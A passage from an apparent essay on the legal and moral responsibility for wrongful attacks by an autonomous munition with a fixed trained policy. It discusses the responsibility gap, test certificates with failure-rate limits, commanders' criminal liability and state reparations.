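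A certificate that gives only a rate would be the same in both cases. Reviewers could therefore add a limit on how many munitions commanders may launch before someone reviews the results. With a limit of 50, the worst night would have 50 wrongful attacks instead of 1,000. Commanders would have to give up large simultaneous attacks, which may be why they wanted the munition. They could instead use several differently trained policies, but each policy would need its own certificate, and the policies might still share some faults.

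Soldiers' mistakes are not fully independent either. A false intelligence report can mislead a whole battalion, and by 2003 the Army had generally trained its Patriot operators to trust the software. Shared software also lets developers correct a known fault in every copy at once. Overall, the comparison with soldiers supports using the munition before its tests are complete, but only in small numbers.

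### Whether anyone is to blame

Suppose officials follow all of this advice, and the munition still destroys a weather station and kills the technician. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with some machines, nobody can fairly be blamed for such a death. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.

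With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to do that. Matthias argues that this division of responsibility fails for machines that learn. The munition's crew followed the manual, and its engineers carried out the training correctly, but none of them could have predicted the attack on the weather station.

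Matthias's argument only partly fits the munition. Several of his examples keep learning in use, such as an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building, so their makers can't know what they will become. The munition's policy stays fixed after testing, so its developers can study the exact version that will fly. But Matthias also stresses that nobody can inspect a neural network and see what information it contains or lacks, and this applies equally to the munition.

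The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, or the commanding officer, who did not control its choice, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Because he held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

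Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard disagrees both with those who want to halt the technology and with those who accept the gap but hope to bridge it. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also argues that autonomous AI does not cause one.

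One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that whoever fields a weapon knowing that its tests are incomplete accepts the risk. Matthias's own account of manuals supports this, because a certificate with a 1.2% limit is a kind of manual, and an official who signs it can't later claim to have expected perfection. The Department of Defense recommends that officials formally document, before deployment, how much risk they accept.

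It may still be unclear who is responsible. The department's guidebook states that removing human control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. But Massingham and McKenzie hold in *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial* that the military personnel who decide to use a weapon are ultimately responsible for what happens. If each group relies on the other to answer for the technician's death, neither may do so. Naming an official on the certificate would prevent this, but blaming that official for an attack nobody foresaw might still be unfair.

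### Foreseeing a failure and foreseeing this attack

The official who signs the certificate knows that the munition might attack something other than an air-defense radar, but not that it will attack a particular weather station on a particular night. Whether that difference matters depends on the kind of responsibility being assigned.

It matters little for moral blame. People blame drunk drivers, who don't know whom they will hit, for taking an unreasonable risk with other people's lives. By the same reasoning, the official is to blame if the risk was unreasonable, for instance if a safer weapon was available. If the risk was reasonable, the official may not be to blame, like a surgeon whose patient dies in an operation worth attempting. Matthias would describe a death for which nobody is at fault as a loss that society bears collectively. But the technician, unlike most surgical patients,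 did not consent to the risk.

It is harder to assign blame for a behavior the certificate doesn't cover. Suppose the munition circles low over a hospital for ten minutes, and patients die in the panic. The official knew only that the tests might have missed something, which is true of tests on any machine. It seems unfair to blame the official for not predicting the circling, but reasonable to ask how hard the testers looked for behaviors outside their list. An official who knew they had checked only where the warhead landed would have a poor excuse.

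International criminal law requires far more foresight. As Massingham and McKenzie explain, the International Criminal Court can generally convict people only if they intended the prohibited result or knew that it was "virtually certain", so recklessness is not enough. A commander who launches one munition with a failure rate of at most 1.2% cannot be virtually certain that it will fail.

This is less simple in a large campaign, where a commander could be virtually certain that some attack will go wrong without knowing which one. If the true rate of wrongful attacks is 1% and the commander launches 1,000 munitions, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 99.996%. This is probably not enough for a conviction, because the same is true of almost any long bombing campaign, and prosecutors would still have to show what the commander knew about a particular attack. The 1.2% on the certificate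 is also only an upper limit. The true rate could be zero, so the commander cannot be certain from a clean test record that any attack will go wrong.

But if tests have shown that the munition attacks emitters that fall silent, a commander who launches it to reach a weather radar at six, when the radar shuts down every evening, may well be virtually certain of the result. Massingham and McKenzie therefore value weapons reviews as evidence of what the user knew, and they want armed forces to record who received the findings. Unfortunately, this gives commanders an incentive to avoid test reports, because those who never see them are harder to convict.

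Commanders can also be criminally responsible for violations that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. Scherer argues that the commander must have had information warning of that type of violation, and that general foreseeability is not enough. He doubts that officers would have such information about a weapon that learns in use, since they would need to know what each one had learned in earlier battles. The rule is also hard to apply to a munition because lawyers developed it for human subordinates who commit crimes, which a munition can't do.

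Scherer's concern about individual units doesn't apply to the munition, because every copy has the same policy. After the first attack on a silent weather radar, a report to all commanders would warn each of them about every munition they have. They would then find it much harder to claim they could not have foreseen a second attack. But this works only if someone identifies the cause of the first attack and sends the report.

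A state can be responsible for a wrongful attack even if no individual has committed a crime. Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, the conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, and a state that breaks its international obligations owes reparations. The law is less settled on whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks those obligations. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States later compensated the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

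A state might argue that the munition's attack was an unforeseen event beyond its control, which can excuse a breach under the 2001 articles. But the excuse doesn't apply if the state helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. A government that built the munition, read that up to 1.2% of its flights might end in a wrongful attack, and launched it anyway would have difficulty showing that it had done neither.

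If reasonable mistakes are lawful, a court would ask how carefully the state tested the munition and whether it respected the limits of those tests. Unlike in the commander's criminal trial, ignorance that came from careless testing would then count against the state. The certificate could help the state if its entries were sound and the launch was within the approved conditions. It could help the technician's family if the state had flown all 300 live tests in summer and then launched the munition in a snowstorm.
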